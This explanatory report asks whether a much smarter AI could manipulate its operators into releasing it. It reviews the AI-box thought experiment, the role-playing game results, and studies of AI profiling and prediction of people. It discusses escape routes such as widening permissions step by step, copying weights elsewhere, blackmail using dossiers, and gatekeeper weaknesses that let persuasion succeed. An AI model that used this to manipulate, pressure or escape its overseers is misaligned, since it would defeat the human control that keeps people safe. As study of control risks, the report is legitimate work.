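# Could a much smarter AI manipulate its operators into setting it free?

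## What is the claim, and what would "freedom" mean?

An AI box is a real or imagined set-up in which an AI's only contact with the world is conversation with its operators, the people who run, test or supervise it. People who favour boxes argue that an AI that can only talk can do little harm, even if its aims turn out to be bad, and that its makers can meanwhile study it and use its answers. The best-known objection is that an AI far more intelligent than its operators might understand them so well that it could talk them into releasing it.

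*AI Boxing*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed the subject, separates the question of whether people can stop the AI from acting on the world from whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. The first depends a good deal on cables, locks and software, while the second depends on human psychology and how the organisation running the AI makes decisions.

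### How the claim took shape

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of the objection at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, given some years to think, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

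The masters in this story take some advice because it looks useful, and this leads to the prisoner's release, which they never agreed to. Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than a human, but no better. The story's weak spot is that the masters can hardly type more than a page in the few minutes that pass outside, so the prisoner has years to think but learns almost nothing new about the people he must influence. He needs some other source of knowledge about them.

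The familiar wording of the argument comes from a short 2002 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware with a single channel to its original programmers. The other replies that this might contain an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one beyond human intelligence, would talk its way out of even the best box because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker insists that anyone can keep saying no, and the other answers that the AI would make its listener want to say yes. Yudkowsky's strongest claim was that such a mind "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He supported it with role-playing games in which a person played the AI.

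Six years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, gave the sentence in its longer form, "Humans are not secure systems", as the standard reply to anyone who proposes isolation. The phrase borrows from computer security, where an attacker looks for an unusual input that makes a program do something its owner never intended. Yudkowsky also answered people who cannot imagine any words that would change their minds, writing that their failure means only that they have not found such words yet. He is right that a gatekeeper who cannot think of the fatal argument may still be vulnerable to one, but this does not prove that such an argument exists.

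In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among the six skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. The other five are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Social manipulation covers modelling people as well as persuading them. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sums up its uses as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging courses of action that the AI favours.

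Bostrom called these skills "superpowers", a word he reserved for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could fall well short of that standard and still persuade one tired engineer to release it. Bostrom also thought an AI could use one skill to gain another. An AI that is clumsy with people but very good at AI research might build itself the social ability it lacks. If so, we can infer little about later systems' social skills from an early system's awkwardness.

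Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review the same guide quotes, doubted that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans command over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis was writing about power in general, but his doubt also applies to persuasion. A very large gain in intelligence might bring only a modest gain in influence over a particular person, and we can't infer the size of that gain from the word "superintelligence".

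The claim has since become less tied to the idea of an AI confined in a box. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, The Spectator reported their view that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first, and might have to manipulate them into doing so.

### The people and the terms

An operator is anyone who runs, tests or supervises an AI system and has some say over what it may do. For example, an office administrator who chooses which shared folders an AI assistant may open is an operator. A gatekeeper is the person whose consent the AI needs to get what it wants. The two roles often fall to different people. A tester may talk to a system regularly without any power to change its access, while a manager who has never used it approves such changes.

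Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A friend who talks you into cycling to work has persuaded you. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The paper says that persuasion usually involves intent but doesn't require it, because a system may change a user's mind even though its designers never meant it to and nobody can say whether the system itself intended to. This report doesn't require intent either, but a definition limited to beliefs is too narrow for the case of release, because a gatekeeper can click "approve" and let the AI out while still having doubts.

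Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. A seller who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer is manipulating them. The old claim covers both fair and unfair means. An AI might obtain its release with an honest argument, even a good one. But the gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the argument is good, since a much smarter speaker could make a bad one look the same.

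Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows, wants and believes, and to act on that understanding. A father uses it when he hides a birthday present in the one cupboard his daughter never opens. Computer programs have shown an ability that serves the same purpose in games. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players bargain in private. Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people. Burtell and Woodside credit part of its success to predicting what the other players intended and fitting its messages to those predictions.

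They also describe an earlier Meta program, which played a version of Diplomacy without talking and had learned only by playing against itself. It beat humans in a two-player form of the game but did extremely badly among programs that had learned from human play. Burtell and Woodside suspect that the quirks of human decision-making confound a program that was never exposed to them. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would have had the same trouble, as would any AI that reasons brilliantly but knows little about people. Present-day language models differ because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

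### What an AI could be granted

In the original picture, freedom is a single event. Yudkowsky made this explicit in the rules he wrote for later games after playing two in 2002. The player in the AI's role wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a complicated machine, or to allow a restricted internet connection meant only for fetching information, does not count as a win, although Yudkowsky granted that a real AI could obviously use such things to get loose. The restriction suited his aim of testing the boldest form of the claim, but the excluded cases matter more than the permitted one to anyone worried about actual systems.

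Few AI systems now start out sealed off from the internet. In a later answer, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky treats the debate over boxes as belonging to a time when AI was still a thought experiment and optimists could say that nobody would be foolish enough to connect one straight to the internet. Most laboratories, according to the same answer, train their models on online cloud services. By 2026 many AI systems work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's mail system. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, is online from the time it starts work.

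Usefulness explains much of the change. A system that nobody may consult or observe is safe and worthless, and every connection that makes it more useful also gives it another way to affect the world. An agent of this kind has no single door to get through. It has a set of permissions, which people can widen or narrow, and "freedom" is mostly a matter of how far they have gone in widening them. An AI that wanted more room could ask for several things:

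- network access, meaning a connection to the internet or to a company's internal systems where before it could only answer in a chat window;
- wider permissions, such as the right to spend money, to send messages that nobody has read first, or to change software on which other people depend;
- less supervision, which could mean fewer records of its actions, fewer human checks, or longer stretches of work between one check and the next;
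- copies of itself elsewhere, on machines that its developer does not control;
- public release, when the developer offers the model to customers or lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

An engineer can switch network access on and off in a moment, although switching it off doesn't undo what the AI did in between. A model's weights are harder to take back, whether they are stolen or published willingly. Burtell and Woodside point out that a thief could copy them across the whole internet, which is impossible with stolen centrifuges or uranium. A decision to publish weights also usually involves more people. An AI seeking public release would probably have to persuade a good part of a company, whereas one seeking access to an extra folder might need to persuade only one busy administrator.

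An AI can gain freedom through a series of small permissions. An operator may give an agent access to a test server in March, let it install software in May and stop reading its daily reports in July, each time for a sensible reason, without ever deciding to set it free. This makes the claim harder to test against real events. People often widen an AI's permissions because it works well and the approvals are a nuisance. If those are the only reasons, the AI has gained some freedom without manipulating anyone.

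### Four links

The claim that a much smarter AI could understand its operators well enough to talk its way out is really several claims joined together. For it to succeed in a given case, all of these have to be true:

1. The AI can model the person who decides, from what it knows about people in general and what it learns about this one.
2. The model reveals something that would move that person to agree.
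3. It moves the person even if he or she has had training in refusing and expects the attempt.
4. That person's consent is enough.

Predicting how someone will respond is different from being able to change their response, and much of the claim's force comes from treating the two as the same. You can know that a stubborn friend will refuse a request and still have no way to persuade them. Similarly, a flawless model of a gatekeeper might show only that nothing the AI could say in the time available would work. Yudkowsky's remark about unfinished searches also applies to the AI's own search, which may find nothing.

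Operators' training and their expectation of manipulation are a separate obstacle. Something that would sway a person over dinner may fail with the same person at work, where she knows the system might try to manipulate her and has a written rule to follow.

Yudkowsky's rules assume that the gatekeeper's consent is enough to free the AI. A single gatekeeper makes the decision and has both the physical ability and the recognised right to carry it out. Yudkowsky listed variants with a committee, including one in which the AI could speak to each member secretly and the members could tell one another what was said, but he left them for others to try. He also warned that where security is lax enough, an AI might escape by persuading someone who is able to release it but has no right to, such as a night janitor with a mobile phone.

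The four links concern only capability, meaning whether an AI could talk its way out. Whether it would want to is a question of motive, which Bostrom covered in a separate chapter. An AI could have either the ability or the motive without the other, so a researcher who instructs a model to be as persuasive as possible learns about its ability but not its inclinations.

The claim is less likely to hold than any one of its four steps, because it requires all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of holding and that the four are independent. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. On these figures, someone who finds every step more likely than not should still expect the whole claim to fail.

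However, the links are not independent, which can change the result substantially. An AI that models people well is probably also better at finding what influences them, which raises the figure to at most 70%. But an organisation might give sole authority only to the staff who are hardest to influence. Consent would then be sufficient only where the AI could not get it, and the figure would fall, in principle to zero.

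The 24% figure also doesn't measure the chance that an AI gets loose by any means. An AI could exploit a software flaw without persuading anyone. It could give the kind of advice Vinge described, which people follow without seeing where it leads. It could also skip the modelling if a plain appeal worked on a fair share of listeners and it could reach enough of them. So a weak step in the chain doesn't prove that an AI is secure, and an escape through a software flaw wouldn't show that an AI can talk anyone into releasing it.

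## What did the AI-box role-playing games show?

Other people later began playing the role-playing game that Yudkowsky had used to support his claim. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They exchange typed messages in private for an agreed time, usually at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to refute people who could not imagine being convinced against their will.

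A gatekeeper can win by typing "no" every few minutes until the time is up, so the AI player's position looks hopeless. This didn't trouble Yudkowsky, who told another member of the list that role-playing should give both sides a fair chance, but that "no chance" would have been a fair answer to the question here.

### The rules

The players in the first two games had agreed on little more than secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards. They let the AI player lie and manipulate freely during the conversation, but not offer real-world rewards or make real-world threats. The AI can promise the gatekeeper a fortune within the game, but the person playing it can't offer real money beyond a stake that both players agree on beforehand.

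The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player can claim to have met demands that no human player could meet. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both then treat the cure as real. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when he inspects the AI's code.

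Without these rules, the game would stall as soon as the gatekeeper asked for something the person playing the AI couldn't produce. But the rules also take away time to think and an independent check on what the AI says, two protections a real operator would have.

Both players must keep the conversation secret unless both agree to reveal it. When someone asked for the transcripts in 2002, Yudkowsky refused because he expected readers to say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and keep believing they were immune. His concern is reasonable, since an AI player might have chosen different words for those readers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning what persuaded anyone.

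### Who won

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He had promised the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 for holding out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out, so giving in would now cost a gatekeeper real money. He played three of these games, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his record to three wins and two losses. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way".

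The other well-documented series is by Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who lost a first game as the AI and tried again in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, but only one was as the AI, against an experienced gatekeeper called SoundLogic. In the other, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI player to concede. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then reports two losses as the AI, for much higher stakes. *All of Tuxedage's Comments + Replies* mentions a later win over a player called DEA7TH but doesn't give a full account. That win brought Tuxedage's record as the AI to two wins and three losses.

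Two more players describe games they lost. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer known as Datawitch describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge as a waste of time because the outcome seemed certain. In *Gatekeeper Victory*, a user called Double describes losing as the AI. Double's plan failed almost at once, and Double played on for a while with no other ideas before forfeiting.

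| When | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Not named | High; exact sum not public | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Not named | High; exact sum not public | Not released |
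| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Not named | High; exact sum not public | Not released |
| By early 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not known | Not released |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | AI player conceded |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more if released | Released |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 more if released | Not released |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 more if released | Not released |
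| 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Not known | Released |
| Not dated | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Not dated | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player forfeited |

The AI player won six of these thirteen games, but that can't be treated as a success rate because the table leaves out many other games. According to LessWrong's entry on boxing, Justin Corwin played 26 more, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and won "many" of them. The entry gives no exact figure. Tuxedage recalled four or five games with public transcripts, all of which the gatekeeper won, and SoundLogic had won every earlier game he played as gatekeeper. At least thirty known games therefore can't be counted properly, and nobody knows how many others were played.

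Gatekeepers probably won most of the missing games. In the discussion under Datawitch's account, a winning gatekeeper wondered whether people bother to report a win that everybody expected. In 2013 Tuxedage called victories by the AI player "the exception rather than the norm" among a great many games. If the six releases came from 200 games, for example, the release rate would be 3% instead of 46%.

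### Can anyone trust the reported releases?

Critics in the same discussion pointed out that secrecy leaves room for less interesting explanations. An AI player might have broken the rules by offering a real bribe, or a gatekeeper might have agreed to report a release so that other people would take the dangers of AI more seriously. The second explanation is somewhat plausible on a forum where many people already took those dangers seriously. It fits the 2002 games less well, because Yudkowsky's stated policy then was to play only against people who proposed boxing as a safety measure. He thought his later, paying opponents were merely curious.

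One critic proposed that a trusted outsider read each transcript and answer a few questions about it. Tuxedage had already done something close to this. Leotal, the gatekeeper from the first game, read the record of the game SoundLogic lost and confirmed that both players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. The checkers were members of the same small community, but they had no obvious reason to lie. It seems very likely that at least some of the releases were genuine, and one genuine release is enough to refute the claim that no human could persuade a determined gatekeeper to release the AI.

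It is harder to tell how determined the gatekeepers were. Tuxedage estimated that about twenty people wanted to be gatekeeper for every person willing to play the AI, and chose the two high-stakes opponents by taking the highest bids. Someone who pays $300 to face a famous manipulator is paying for the experience, partly to find out whether the manipulation works. Both of these gatekeepers held out, but they said that they had come close to losing and that the money was well spent. Tuxedage wondered whether they were just justifying what they had paid.

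Both the gatekeepers and Tuxedage, who played the AI, may have been too confident before these games. SoundLogic first put the chance of losing to Tuxedage at 1%, raised it to 10% after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Alexei put it at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper at under 1%, and both won. Tuxedage had put the chance of winning those two games at 90% and 85%.

### What was missing from the game

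A gatekeeper who gives in during a game harms no one. Datawitch knew that Ra would not destroy the world if released from the chat, and one commenter asked how such a release could tell us anything about a person who believed that the AI might. The gatekeeper can lose only money and pride, and the results in the table weakly suggest that money matters. In the five games where giving in would have cost the gatekeeper hundreds or thousands of dollars, the AI player won once. In the six where it would have cost at most $40, or where nobody reported a stake, the AI player won four times. These numbers are tiny, and the games differed in other ways. Alexei, for example, had negotiated the right to decide the facts of the imaginary world, and believed afterwards that he would have lost without it. Even so, we would expect this pattern if some gatekeepers gave in partly because they had little money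 to lose.

The requirement to keep listening also favours the AI player. Double's plan relied on it, and Double agreed with a commenter who objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and have the AI shut down. Tuxedage's stricter version required gatekeepers to read and answer every message and banned them from doing anything else during the game. An operator at work can close the window, take a break or ask a colleague for an opinion.

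SoundLogic's later change of mind shows why a pause before release could matter. When asked later whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic thought about it for a while and said it didn't, describing having been in something like a "phase" that lasted quite a while. Regret would be useless if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. A rule delaying any release by two days might have prevented this one, although Yudkowsky's rules allowed the AI player to skip those two days with a sentence.

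Privacy may have had a similar effect. Datawitch defended the secrecy rule by arguing that the conversation would have gone differently if both players had expected strangers to read it. That is probably true, because people are more careful about being fooled in public, and it limits what we can conclude about workplaces where colleagues can read the logs.

Finally, every gatekeeper knew that a person was playing the AI. This could make a gatekeeper less careful, since nothing dangerous could get out. It could also make the AI player's job harder, because the gatekeeper knew that any cure the player offered was imaginary and that the player wasn't really imprisoned or suffering. A real AI might have an actual cure to offer, or might convince its operator that it was suffering.

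### The AI player's handicaps

People who take the games seriously reply that the AI player worked under much worse conditions than a real AI would. Datawitch notes that Ra had one evening, while an AI might talk to the same operator for eight hours a day. Ra also had ordinary human intelligence and knowledge, and could win only through a voluntary release. If a person can sometimes succeed under these restrictions, something far more capable ought to do better without them.

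The argument gives good reason to expect a more capable system to do better, but we can't infer how much better, because all the players were human and nobody measured how their skill affected the results. Ra had also lived with the gatekeeper, an advantage an AI might lack. Datawitch answers that an AI could learn as much from years of private chat logs. It might, if it had them, but knowing someone doesn't guarantee success. Tuxedage had met Alexei before their game and researched and prepared harder for it than for any other, but still lost, and blamed this mainly on having misread Alexei's personality.

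### How far to change your mind

The games are good evidence that being unable to imagine what someone would say to talk you into releasing an AI is a poor reason to think no one could. Several people reasoned this way and lost, and Alexei, who won, also concluded that his own reasoning had been a poor way to judge. It is sensible to trust your resistance less and to want safeguards that don't depend on it.

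The games are only weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed against the staff of a real laboratory. They mainly test the second of the argument's four links, whether anything the AI could say would persuade the person. They provide some evidence about the third, because the gatekeepers expected the attempt, but none is known to have had professional training in refusing. They can't test the fourth, because the rules assume it. Prison guards and parole boards, who hear pleas for release as part of their jobs, are a closer comparison in these respects.

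A low success rate would still be worrying if an AI could try many times. At 3% per conversation, the chance of at least one release in a hundred independent conversations is about 95%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a gatekeeper who has refused ten times will probably refuse an eleventh, and colleagues can warn one another. Still, the games give good reason to doubt that an organisation can rely on each of its staff never to give in.

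A better test would recruit gatekeepers who had no interest in the game, let them walk away or consult someone, give them a serious reason to refuse, and count every result. One commenter under Datawitch's account proposed a bet that would at least give the gatekeeper a serious reason to refuse. The commenter would stake $10,000 as gatekeeper against an AI player's $1,000, or up to ten times as much on each side. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept, although an AI player who cared only about money should do so if they expected to win more than one game in eleven.

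## How well can an AI model an individual person?

Before an AI can persuade an operator to set it free, it has to model that operator. The word "model" covers three separate abilities. An AI might infer facts about an operator, such as her age, her home town or whether she has money worries. It might predict what she will do, for instance that she will refuse a request for network access. Or it might predict how a particular message would change what she does.

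To manipulate an operator, an AI needs to predict how a message would change her decision, not just what she will decide. Suppose an operator approves 2% of requests to release the AI, whatever the AI writes. Someone who always forecasts a refusal will be right 98% of the time, but to choose its words the AI needs to know how much more likely she is to agree after reading one message than another. For this operator the difference is zero. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting people's behaviour and planning how to change the mental states that produce it.

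Facts and forecasts about a person still matter, because an AI would use them to guess how a message will affect that person. They are also much easier to test, so most of the evidence is about them.

### Inferring facts

By 2023, language models could infer a good deal about strangers from their online comments. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own answers about 85% of the time. The researchers had worked out those answers by reading the profiles, so some may be wrong. In one illustration, a writer complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

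*IP-Dialog* (2025) compared language models with human annotators on questions that depended on a speaker's personal attributes. The people scored 68.8 out of 100 on average, while GPT-4o scored 81.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.4. The dialogues were synthetic, however, and may contain clearer clues than real ones.

The Reddit users had no particular reason to hide their home towns from a language model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has studied the harder case in which people do have a reason to hide something. In a guessing game that was part of the research behind its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), one player hides a personal fact and the other tries to work it out. The institute collected 5,060 conversations and tested 35 models released from 2024 to 2026. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence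 Humans*, institute researcher Gausen (2025) described deception games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets from them.

The result is striking because these people had a reason to keep quiet. But Gausen gave no accuracy figures in the talk and didn't say how skilled the human competitors were, so "superhuman" may mean better than ordinary players rather than better than an experienced interrogator. The institute has also compared models with people at predicting someone's goals and intentions, which are closer to what a persuader needs to know than a home town is.

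An AI with web access can learn about its operator without being told anything. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. AI agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the dossiers on themselves rated them as highly accurate, and their median guess was that a person would have needed 30 hours to produce one. One dossier gave overlapping dates for two relationships, which exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought "well hidden".

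The agents matched the investigators but didn't surpass them, so the main change is the price. Hardly anyone would pay an investigator to research every engineer on a team, but an AI could do it cheaply. An AI could also pressure an operator by threatening to reveal a secret such as an affair, which would take no subtle understanding of her because most people fear exposure. Most of a dossier is less directly useful. The AI could learn that an operator looks after her elderly father and still be unable to predict whether mentioning him would soften her or make her wary.

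### Predicting answers and choices

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular person by simulating 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and opinions. They also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the paper) one person's material, held back the answers they wanted to test, and told the model to respond as that person would.

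The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's answers are. The other useful comparison is a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual and always gives the group's most common or average answer.

| What the simulation had to predict | Typical answer for everyone | Simulation from demographic facts | Simulation from interview and surveys | Same people, two weeks later |
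|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (share correct; higher is better) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality scores (average error on a 1–5 scale; lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games (average error on a 0–1 scale; lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Demographic facts such as age, race and party were almost useless for predicting survey answers. With the interview and surveys together, the simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the typical answer and the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Part of the interview was enough for most of the benefit. A simulation built from the interview alone scored 69.4%, and it still scored 67.1% after Park and colleagues removed four fifths of the transcript. Many operators probably type more than the remaining fifth to an AI in a week, although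 people debugging software say less about their childhood and politics than people who are asked about them in an interview.

Predictions were much less accurate for economic games, which are standard tests of generosity and trust. In these games, a player might divide a sum with a stranger or decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. A two-hour interview about a person's life did not improve the predictions, and no simulation was clearly more accurate than the group average. The models overestimated how far people would act to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

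This failure matters more for the question of release than the success with surveys does. A gatekeeper who approves a request faces the consequences, so the decision is more like a game played for money than a survey question about confidence in the Supreme Court. The simulations also fell furthest short of people's own consistency in the games, so a better model has more room to improve there.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports poor results for a wider range of questions. Its 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, a simple prediction based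 on the twins' answers could account for 4% of the variation in the real ones. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same kind of model with no information about the individual.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap between these two sets of results. Park and colleagues used a survey about religion, politics and family, where one answer gives a strong hint about the next. Opinions about a hiring algorithm are newer and less settled. An AI's request for more freedom would also be new to most operators, so their old opinions may be a poor guide to their response.

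An AI that knows enough about people in general may be able to predict an individual's behaviour without a file on that person. *Centaur* (2024) further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, the formulas psychologists use to describe how people learn or weigh risks. It also still predicted behaviour well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

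*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether such predictions show that the model works the way a human mind does. An AI trying to influence people would only need the predictions to be accurate, but how it makes them matters in unfamiliar situations. A system that had learned the patterns of laboratory tasks without the reasons behind them could fail without warning when predicting an engineer's response to a plea for release.

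### Predicting the effect of a message

Far fewer researchers have tested whether AI can predict a change of mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as selling something, or good for the user.

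Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The models therefore predicted better than chance whose ratings had changed and in which direction, but even the best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

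The errors were still large. People's ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of about 16 points. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points. The other three had average errors between 15.6 and 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change.

Adding personal information made little difference. When Shen and colleagues included each person's demographic details and personality scores, DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and the other two models' correlations barely changed. The conversation may already have contained most of the useful information in the profile. The models may also have been unable to use the personality scores.

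Shen and colleagues also tried several automatic tests for manipulative language, and nearly all were useless for predicting how much people's opinions changed. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A friendly, unremarkable conversation may change someone's opinion when one full of recognisable tricks does not. An AI therefore couldn't plan its words by collecting known tactics, and an overseer who watches for those tactics may miss the conversations that change people's minds.

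This test was easier than a persuader's task in one important way. The models judged how a conversation had turned out after seeing all of it, including the person's replies, while an AI choosing its next message has to predict the effect beforehand. On the other hand, all four models were well behind the best ones of December 2026, and the researchers hadn't trained them to make these predictions. The ratings also concerned mild everyday opinions, and participants gave them straight after the chat. The results show that predicting belief change is hard for ordinary models, but the test didn't measure how much better a specialised or much more intelligent system would do.

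An AI could get a perfect score on such a test without being able to tell which message would work best on each person. Some people may be easily persuaded by almost anything, and a model that recognised them would do well at predicting who changed their mind even if it couldn't match messages to people. To check whether it could, we would have to see how the same person, in the same state of mind, responded to a different message, which is impossible once they have heard the first. Researchers instead give two messages to two randomly chosen groups, but this measures the average difference in effect, not the difference for any one person. Trials of personalised messages come closer, because they test whether matching the message to the person makes it more persuasive.

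The five psychology experiments in Park and colleagues' study give some idea of how well a simulation predicts these averages. Each experiment compared people in different conditions, for example to see how someone's apparent intentions affect the blame they receive. The simulations were good at ranking the five effects from small to large, with a correlation of 0.92. But even with interviews and surveys to draw on, they typically produced effects about five times as large as the real ones.

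Five experiments are very few, and none of them tested persuasive messages. Still, they suggest that an AI that practised on a simulated operator before approaching the real one might correctly pick the more promising of two approaches, but be far too confident that the chosen approach would work.

### Error that no intelligence removes

Better AI will surely overcome some of these limits, but part of the error in predicting people doesn't come from a lack of intelligence.

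The best-known demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The organisers had data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables describing each child's life from birth to age nine. They invited teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. Many of the 160 teams that took part used the machine-learning methods of the time.

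The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple formula with four variables, chosen by a researcher who knew the subject, did almost as well, even though the entries could use thousands more facts about each child.

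If two children have exactly the same record but one gets good grades at 15 and the other gets bad ones, no method that uses only the record can predict both correctly. Statisticians write an outcome as *Y* = *f*(*X*) + *ε*, where *X* is everything in the record, *f*(*X*) is the best possible prediction from it, and *ε* is the remainder. A more intelligent forecaster can get closer to *f* but cannot reduce *ε*. If the record can account for at most 30% of the variation in grades, the highest possible score is 0.3, however intelligent the forecaster.

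More information can make some of that remainder predictable. If the record left out a child's poor eyesight, an eye test would help. Other causes haven't happened yet when the forecaster makes a prediction. A parent may have an accident when the child is twelve, or a good teacher may arrive at the school. We can't determine the exact limit of prediction from the competition, and better methods might still find something that 160 teams missed. But the best entries were only slightly better than a four-variable formula, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than a lack of skill.

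People are unpredictable on a smaller scale too. When participants in Park and colleagues' study retook a survey two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones only 79.5% of the time. A simulation could predict their answers more accurately than that. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question 88% of the time, depending on her mood and what she has just read. If we ask her twice, her answers will match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). A forecaster who knew her leaning perfectly would always predict "yes" and be right 88% of the time, but would still get about one answer in eight wrong.

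An operator who is almost certain to refuse is easy to predict. Chance matters most when an operator is wavering, because her decision might depend on how well she slept or on a colleague's remark at lunch. An AI might detect that she is wavering and still be unable to predict her decision.

### Steering without a forecast

A good reply to the evidence from Fragile Families is that an AI trying to get free only has to steer a conversation, not forecast someone's life. Steering depends on noticing and correcting errors. A driver can't predict every gust of wind, but she can stay on course by turning the wheel when the car drifts. The competing teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead and couldn't adjust afterwards, whereas an AI can read each reply before it writes the next message.

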